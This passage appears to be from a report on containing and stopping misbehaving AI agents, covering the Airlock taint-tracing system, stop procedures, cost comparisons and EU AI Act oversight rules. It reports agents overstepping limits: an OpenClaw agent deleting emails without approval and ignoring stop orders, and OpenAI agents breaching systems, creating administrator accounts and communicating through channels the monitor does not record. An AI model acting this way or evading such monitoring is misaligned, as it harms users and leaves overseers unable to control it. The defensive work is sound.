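Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to trace an error while the agents are still working. At each *site*, a place where agents run, a program separate from the agents carries their messages, gives them shared data and performs their external actions. The program logs each step, and a central coordinator combines the logs into a graph with an arrow from each output to the work that used it.

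Work is *tainted* if it produced the faulty output, or if it used something that was already tainted. Airlock applies the same rule to shared conversations, since a later turn can rely on an earlier one. For the kettle, the trace would look like this:

| Time | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 09:40 | The billing agent reads the list | Unaffected, because the kettle is not on it yet |
| 09:55 | The refund agent adds the kettle | This version of the list is faulty |
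| 09:57 | The support agent reads the list | Tainted |
| 10:00 | The operator raises the alert | The stock agent is unaffected until it reads the support agent's message |

Recording all this slowed programs by 35% to 127% in Kim and colleagues' system and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes a later system for connected web services that used 19% to 30% more processor time on one application. In Airlock, handing a small task to another agent took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 under A2A. Whole workflows still finished within 8.5% of A2A's time, because the agents spent most of their time on the tasks themselves.

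### Quarantine or a minimum-cost cut

Airlock's default response is *full quarantine*, which pauses all tainted work, blocks its outgoing actions and holds its outputs. The support agent would stop giving vouchers, but it would also stop answering customers, including those who aren't asking about kettles.

The alternative is an *optimised cut*, which blocks only the routes from tainted work to *protected effects*, the actions that the company has decided an error must never reach. Suppose the company protects vouchers and supplier orders but not ordinary replies:

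```
                              ┌→ vouchers (protected)
faulty list → support agent ──┼→ stock agent → supplier orders (protected)
                              └→ replies to customers
```

Each possible action has a cost that reflects how much healthy work it would interrupt. These costs are invented:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pause the support agent | 10 |
| Withdraw the support agent's voucher permission | 2 |
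| Hold its message to the stock agent | 1 |
| Withdraw the stock agent's ordering permission | 4 |

The coordinator looks for the lowest-penalty set of actions that leaves no route from the faulty list to a protected effect. Pausing the support agent closes both routes, with a penalty of 10. Withdrawing its voucher permission and holding its message also closes both, with a penalty of 3, and the support agent can keep answering customers.

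A cut works only if it arrives before the effect. Airlock counts an action towards the cut only if

*t* + β + *L* < *d*

where *t* is the current time, β an allowance for planning, *L* the time a command needs to take effect at the site, and *d* the earliest time at which the blocked step could happen. The defaults for β and *L* are 50 and 400 milliseconds, so the step must be more than 0.45 seconds away. If the stock agent will receive the message in 0.3 seconds, a hold on the message would be too late. The coordinator must then withdraw the stock agent's ordering permission, which raises the total cost from 3 to 6 and also delays healthy orders.

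To test the value of deadlines, Zhan and colleagues delayed control commands by four seconds. A version that ignored deadlines let a tainted effect through in one of 12 runs, and the normal version let none through. The difference is small but in the direction the formula predicts.

Finding the minimum cut can be very hard when one action blocks steps by several agents. It is much easier when the controls on each agent are nested, so that pausing an agent, for example, also blocks everything that withdrawing one of its permissions would. A standard network-flow method then finds the exact answer. In the main tests, building the graph and finding the cut took about a tenth of a second.

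The agents keep working during that time, so Airlock may at first hold more actions than it needs to. It applies an initial cut and holds new actions from the tainted side, then waits for the sites to confirm and for their logs to reach the coordinator. Once the logs show that no route to a protected effect remains, it calculates a final cut and releases the holds it no longer needs. If a log is missing, it keeps all the holds. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected effect can occur after the sites confirm, provided that the alert names the true source and every action passes through Airlock.

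### A wrong schedule in a smart home

One of the test systems was a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a device schedule once, an assistant uses it to answer questions and operate a desk lamp, and an automation agent runs two other devices without reading it. Zhan and colleagues put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised the alert 15 seconds after the assistant began work. By then the assistant had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs:

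| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers based on the bad schedule | Automation commands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the planner's output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the planner achieved nothing because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. Full quarantine protected the lamp, but simply stopping the planner's team also protected it and gave the same results on all three measures. With the optimised cut, the assistant kept answering, but none of its answers was correct.

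When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, the simplest response, blocking the planner's output, worked best. It kept all 45 answers correct in all five runs, while each of Airlock's modes prevented the read in only one run. This may be partly because of the value the cut assigns to replies. In a simulation that counted wrong replies as worthless, the cut blocked the read in all 120 runs. A company using a cut therefore has to decide whether a wrong answer is better than no answer.

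In a larger test, real language models prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar. The test covered 161 runs with six model set-ups, including GPT 6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5. Whenever a model read a wrong booking, it accepted the booking as correct. Without containment, the agents carried out at least 135 wrong lamp commands and room announcements after the alerts. With either of Airlock's modes, they carried out none. The home controller's own history confirmed that none of the 704 lamp commands Airlock held had reached a lamp.

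Here the optimised cut was more useful than quarantine. When the main planner read the wrong booking, quarantine left all six of the user's questions unanswered. The cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only one question concerned the room with the wrong booking.

### Airlock compared with A2A and LangGraph

Zhan and colleagues also ran seven workflows, each with seven agents at three sites. Programs followed fixed plans in place of AI models, so every method faced the same faults:

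- In one workflow, a wrong value crosses from one team to another and reaches a device and the final report.
- In another, an out-of-date setting persists through a long conversation, even after someone corrects the source.
- A third has a single agent that reads the faulty output and operates a device.
- A fourth starts from a faulty plan that reaches every other agent.
- The remaining three are randomly generated, with 27 to 34 tasks each.

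A run counted as clean if no tainted protected effect occurred between the alert and the end. The researchers also measured how much of the healthy work at risk finished without being done twice:

| Method | Clean runs | Median work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
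| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | No median given |
| LangGraph: return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 runs, each time because another agent had read the bad data before the alert. The researchers tested LangGraph on only three of the workflows. Returning to a checkpoint avoided the bad effects there, but it also reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions, which at the payments company could mean 25 duplicate refunds.

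The evidence for the optimised cut is weaker than the medians suggest. In 36 paired runs, it kept only 2.9 percentage points more work than quarantine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Quarantine also needed less than half as many control messages in a related test, which supports making it the default.

That related test compared 11 methods on Airlock's own runtime, so they all had the same means of enforcement. Stopping the faulty agent's team gave a clean result in only 15 of 54 runs. Blocking every protected kind of action gave a clean result in all 54, but kept a median of only 65% of the work. Tracing the bad data and holding only the tainted outputs and effects was also clean in all 54, and kept a median of 94%. A simpler way of choosing the cut kept a median of 100%, the same as the exact method. Most of the benefit therefore came from tracing, and little from finding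 the optimal cut.

The optimised cut helped much more when tainted agents kept taking undeclared actions and creating new tasks. Both modes were clean in ten runs at the highest rate of such behaviour, but the cut kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept only 54%.

### Late logs, hidden channels and uncertain alerts

In these comparisons, every method received a correct alert naming the faulty output. Airlock has its own detectors for agents that exceed their permissions or time limits, and they caught 35 of 36 such faults. The kettle entry breaks no rule, so a person or another program would have to notice it.

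The operator may notice only a symptom, such as a strange supplier order. Airlock can trace backwards from it, but in 36 tests it always ranked the symptom as the most likely source and the true source second. Starting containment from the symptom gave a clean result in 27 of the 36 runs. It failed in all nine runs of the workflow with the faulty plan, because the plan had also reached agents on other branches. Starting from every possible source would catch those agents but hold more healthy work.

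A record of what an agent read also doesn't show whether the information influenced it. When three coding agents revised a document together, three writes of outdated text led Airlock to mark 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as tainted. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a program that estimates which information actually influenced an agent. On a benchmark its developers built, about 92% of the influences it reported were real, and it found about 94% of the real ones. It analyses records afterwards, so it could help an operator decide which holds to lift, but it could not place holds in time to stop the spread.

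Airlock also assumes that agents don't try to evade it. Axios reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's agents used a completely different mechanism when they rebuilt their message board in July. If agents exchange data through a channel that Airlock doesn't record, the trace misses any agent that reads the data there.

The central coordinator could not keep up with larger systems. Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents across 16, 32 and 63 simulated sites on two machines, and only one of 22 runs was clean. With 63 sites, logs typically reached the coordinator 52 to 91 seconds late, so many effects happened before it had a record of the data behind them. The coordinator never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault, and it released no holds early. The researchers suggest dividing the logs among several coordinators but have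 not tested this. The payments company has twelve agents, slightly more than the roughly ten they consider safe for one coordinator.

### Repairing an agent that has absorbed bad data

After Airlock blocks the vouchers, the support agent still has the kettle in its memory. It may also have written notes based on the faulty list, so correcting the list isn't enough. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on such records, finds that most systems detect or block unsafe behaviour and that recovery remains harder.

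Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a repair method that starts once someone has identified the bad memories:

1. Delete the bad memories and trace the claims, plans and notes that depended on them.
2. Keep any that also have support from an unaffected source.
3. Rerun the affected steps that led to the agent's answer.

In 150 prepared cases, the method corrected the answer in 85.3%. Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved corrected it in 34%, and erasing the agent's whole memory corrected it in 40.7%. The test provides little evidence about cleaning up derived notes, because nearly all of those notes had other support and the method removed none of them.

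The repairs also didn't always last. When the researchers asked the same question again, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed. Rerunning almost every step reduced this to 7.1%, but took an average of 24 model calls instead of about six. The extra calls are probably worthwhile for an agent that can issue vouchers. The rerun must use either a test copy of the voucher system or a service that recognises repeat requests. Otherwise, it could send customers a second voucher.

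## When a broad stop is the better choice

A precise stop works only if the operator knows which agent is at fault and the company has already installed the controls to isolate it. Airlock's guarantee, for example, depends on an alert that correctly identifies the source. If either is missing, interrupting all twelve agents may do less harm than taking the time to single one out.

### What a precise stop can miss

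The case for a broad stop is strongest when a payments key has leaked. Controls on the company's own agents don't affect a thief, so the company has to disable the key for everyone.

A broad stop also makes sense when nobody knows where the fault is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers a hidden fault that lies dormant until something triggers it. It recommends revoking the credentials of agents and automated programs, blocking outgoing connections, turning off automatic forwarding, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. These steps work even if investigators haven't found the trigger or the faulty component.

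The agent may also have access that the operator doesn't know about. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created on one of its own services. Cutting all of an agent's network connections stops it from using such accounts, whether or not the operator has found them.

Sometimes the operator could arrange a precise stop, but not quickly enough. Whether to wait for it depends on what each minute costs.

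### Comparing the costs

Suppose each wrong refund costs the payments company $40. At 60 refunds a minute, the harm is $2,400 a minute. Disabling the shared key at once costs 220 agent-minutes of lost work, if each of the eleven healthy agents needs 20 minutes to get the new key. At $30 an agent-minute, that comes to $6,600. The broad stop is cheaper when

2,400 × *d* > 6,600

where *d* is the number of extra minutes that the precise stop would take. The two methods cost the same at 2.75 minutes. An operator who can disable the refund agent at a gateway within a minute should do that. One who first has to find out which machines run it should probably disable the key, provided the company can keep the new key from the refund agent.

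The break-even time depends heavily on the inputs. If a wrong refund costs only $2, the operator can spend up to 55 minutes arranging a precise stop. If the healthy agents get the new key in 5 minutes instead of 20, the broad stop costs $1,650 and the break-even time falls to about 41 seconds. A company that can replace keys quickly should therefore be more willing to use a broad stop.

A broad stop is also the better choice when the harm is accelerating. If the rate of wrong refunds doubles every minute, for instance because the fault is spreading to other agents, the losses reach $6,600 after about a minute and a half.

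A gateway makes both broad and precise stops cheaper. The operator could pause all twelve agents at the gateway, look for the misbehaving agent and release the others one by one, without issuing a new key. Pausing the eleven healthy agents costs $330 a minute. Even if all eleven stayed paused for ten minutes, the company would lose $3,300, half the cost of replacing the key.

### When the operator may have the wrong agent

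So far the comparison assumes that the precise stop ends the refunds. It won't if the operator has picked the wrong agent or if a thief is sending the requests.

Let *q* be the probability that the precise stop works. If it fails, the operator needs another *m* minutes to notice and then has to make the broad stop anyway. Leaving aside the small cost of idling the wrong agent, the expected cost of trying the precise stop first is

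2,400*d* + (1 − *q*)(2,400*m* + 6,600)

The precise stop is the better first choice only if this is less than $6,600. With *m* at five minutes, the operator needs to be this confident:

| Extra time for the precise stop | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| 1 minute | 77% |
| 2 minutes | 90% |
| 2.75 minutes | 100% |

If two agents are equally likely to be at fault, an operator who picks one has only a 50% chance of being right. That is too low to justify stopping just one, even if the precise stop takes no extra time. But if each agent has separate access, the operator can stop both suspects and leave the other ten running. Idling a healthy agent costs only $30 a minute, so stopping a few suspects is often better than stopping one agent or all twelve.

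A broad stop can also be more disruptive when the company doesn't know which agent is misbehaving. The company should not give the new key to any agent that might be responsible, so some healthy agents may wait much longer than 20 minutes.

### An order of action

With a gateway or fence in place, the operator can usually follow this order, whether stopping one agent or all twelve:

1. *Block new effects.* The operator disables the agent at the gateway or raises the fence. This ends most of the harm quickly and is easy to undo after a false alarm.
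2. *Revoke its credentials.* The block covers only requests that pass through it, and the agent may have another route to the same service.
3. *Save its state.* The operator copies the conversation, working files and queued jobs while the process still exists.
4. *End its processes.* The operator also prevents the supervisor from starting replacements.
5. *Reconcile.* Staff compare the open calls with the service's records before any agent resumes the work.

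Blocking comes first because a revocation may take minutes to reach every checkpoint. If the revocation takes 15 minutes, the refund agent can issue another 900 refunds, which would cost $36,000. Killing the process can wait, because an agent that has lost its access does little harm if left running briefly, and killing it would destroy evidence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) similarly says that in much larger emergencies, a contained system may survive for a time but must lose its capacity to operate freely before recovery begins.

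*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists the same kinds of measures but puts revocation first, followed by blocking network traffic, freezing queues and copying the agent's environment. The order matters little if revocation takes effect immediately.

The saved material should include more than the conversation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists the model, startup prompts, plugins, tool descriptions, memory databases and stored summaries. Investigators who compare only the model with an earlier copy may miss a change elsewhere. The paper also recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, because a malicious agent may attack the backups.

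### When to change the order

If the key has leaked, the operator should revoke it at the payment service first, because the thief's requests bypass the company's gateway.

If the company has no gateway or fence, the operator should start with whatever stops the damage fastest. If the whole agent runs on one machine, that may mean killing its processes, even though this destroys some of its state. There is also no time to copy the state carefully when an agent is deleting its own logs or searching for more credentials. If the machine supports pausing, cutting its network connection and pausing it can prevent further damage while preserving the memory.

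An abrupt stop is sometimes more dangerous than a short delay. Perez gives the example of process plants, such as chemical works, where a sudden stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the equipment down in a set sequence. An agent halfway through moving a customer database could also need an orderly shutdown. The operator might let it finish or undo the current step, but only if that step isn't causing the harm.

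### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, lost control of an agent on her own computer. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can direct through chat apps. Willison (2026) quotes her as saying she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The inbox was so large that the software had to compress the conversation. The compressed version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

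Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. According to Willison's description of her screenshots, she sent three differently worded orders between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept executing commands, so she ran to the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

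Killing the processes appears to have worked. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a message in which Yue told the agent that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". The evidence is her own account, and the news reports include no independent log. One of the agent's commands included a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old, so there may also have been little left to delete when she killed the processes.

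Killing the processes suited this case. The loop and its tools ran on one machine, the agent was sending deletions in small batches, and Yue ended every process instead of just one. There is no sign that the agent had left work in a remote queue. The kill prevented further deletions but could not reverse those the mail service had already accepted.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue afterwards that OpenClaw had a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her longer messages were apparently not on its list of stop phrases, so the model received them as ordinary conversation. Within days, OpenClaw (2026) added several phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". All three of her messages now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

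A list of stop phrases is still fragile. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop deleting my emails" might not trigger a stop. To end background processes, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command, so part of the stop depends on the agent itself. A button that sends a fixed signal to the supervisor would avoid both problems.

### OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026

OpenAI faced a harder choice, because its first warning came before anyone knew how serious the problem was. The agents were taking tests of hacking ability. OpenAI gives this sequence of decisions in its technical report:

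| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop | The agents' activity continued and caused an outage on 4 July |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the affected service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials | Staff made repairs over two days |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | Unauthorised activity recurred on 8 July |
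| 19 July | Staff began stopping the active runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after a new alert | OpenAI had blocked all new runs of the test by 20 July |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved | Staff found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July |

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also reports. Pausing an internal test on 27 June would have delayed some research but interrupted no customers. Responders had also already linked the alert to agents using a shared service in ways OpenAI had not intended, so the decision to continue looks poor even without hindsight.

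It's less clear that a pause would have prevented the break-in. The shutdown on 5 July was broad and preserved the evidence, yet the problem recurred a day after the restart. Axios reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. A broad stop gives the company time to find the cause, but the company loses that benefit if it restarts after fixing only the part of the problem it has noticed.

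In June, OpenAI staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Thirty minutes would be far too long for the refund agent. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to send the notification, so an hour could pass between the monitor's finding and the pause. At $2,400 a minute, that would cost the payments company $144,000. The company's limit should be closer to three minutes. OpenAI is building a system to stop tests automatically if staff don't respond, so that stopping a test wouldn't depend on someone being awake.

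### Who may order a stop

An operator may have the means to stop an agent but lack permission to use them. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly a lack of technical capacity for agentic systems and physical harms. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a company should arrange both the permission and the technical means to stop an agent in advance.

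At the payments company, any on-call engineer should be able to pause one agent or all twelve without asking a manager. If a second approval takes three minutes, the wrong refunds made in that time cost $7,200, which is more than it costs to replace the shared key. Permanent revocation can require more people to agree, because it is harder to reverse and the pause has already limited the harm.

Restarting should also need more authority than pausing. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company-wide access control, reserves some decisions to restore access for the security team, which may interview the user and a manager first. OpenAI's new protocol will specify who can pause activity and who can approve resuming it. The person who approves restarting the refund agent should first see evidence that staff have fixed the cause and settled the open refunds.

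### Authenticating the order

A stop order also needs protection against impostors, who could use it to shut down a company's agents. Neither the words "stop openclaw" nor a display name proves who sent the order. One agent obeyed a stranger who was using its owner's display name.

The order to stop an agent should go to the gateway or supervisor, outside the agent's conversation. The engineer signs in with a personal account and a second factor, such as a security key. The system checks that the engineer may stop that agent, then records the order with its time, target and a unique number. The number lets the system reject the order if someone copies it and sends it again.

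These checks should take seconds. A false order to pause all twelve agents costs about $360 a minute until someone reverses it, while delaying a genuine order costs $2,400 a minute. So it makes sense to accept a somewhat higher risk of false pauses than of false restarts. The company also needs a second way to give the order, in case the usual login system has failed or the agents have compromised it.

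### Practising the stop

People may not press a stop button even when it works and they are allowed to use it. Perez describes a man whose shirt caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. The stop button was marked and anyone could have pressed it, but people passed him for more than 20 minutes without doing so. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

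Companies can reduce such hesitation with drills. *SoK* recommends regular exercises that simulate AI incidents, partly so that companies learn to contain them faster. A tabletop discussion can reveal that nobody knows who may order a stop. A live test with harmless refunds can also measure how long each method takes, how many calls get through and how long the healthy agents wait for a new key. The company can then replace the invented numbers in the cost comparison with its own.

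The tests need to cover unusual states as well as normal work. In June, the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for a fault that made the stop command do nothing while the software was compressing a long conversation at the user's request. A test on an idle agent would have missed this fault. The payments company should try a stop while calls are in progress, while the agent is waiting for approval, after a restart and with one gateway machine disconnected.

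Staff should write the procedure before an agent goes into service. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) argues that organisations should specify recovery at deployment instead of improvising it after an incident. Many organisations probably haven't done this yet, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda published in July, proposes response plans for AI incidents.

### Halting in a safe state under the EU AI Act

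The European Union's AI Act will make some of these preparations compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to step in while it is running, or interrupt it with a stop button or some equivalent control that leaves it halted "in a safe state". This duty applies as far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances.

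The requirement is not yet in force. Under an amending law signed in July 2026, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

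The European Commission's *Article 26* will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the EU AI Act defines it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

An agent that only issues refunds probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but its owners may have other legal reasons to prepare. Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that a responsible director could not approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They reason that the law weighs the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it could prevent.

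Article 14 does not define a safe state. Perez adds that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence it requires and when operation may resume. The right definition of a safe state will differ between systems. Killing the refund agent's three processes would stop it, but four refunds would remain unresolved and a supervisor would be ready to start replacements. The agent could reasonably be considered in a safe state when it cannot issue new refunds, nothing can restart it without approval, and staff have a list of every refund whose outcome is unknown.
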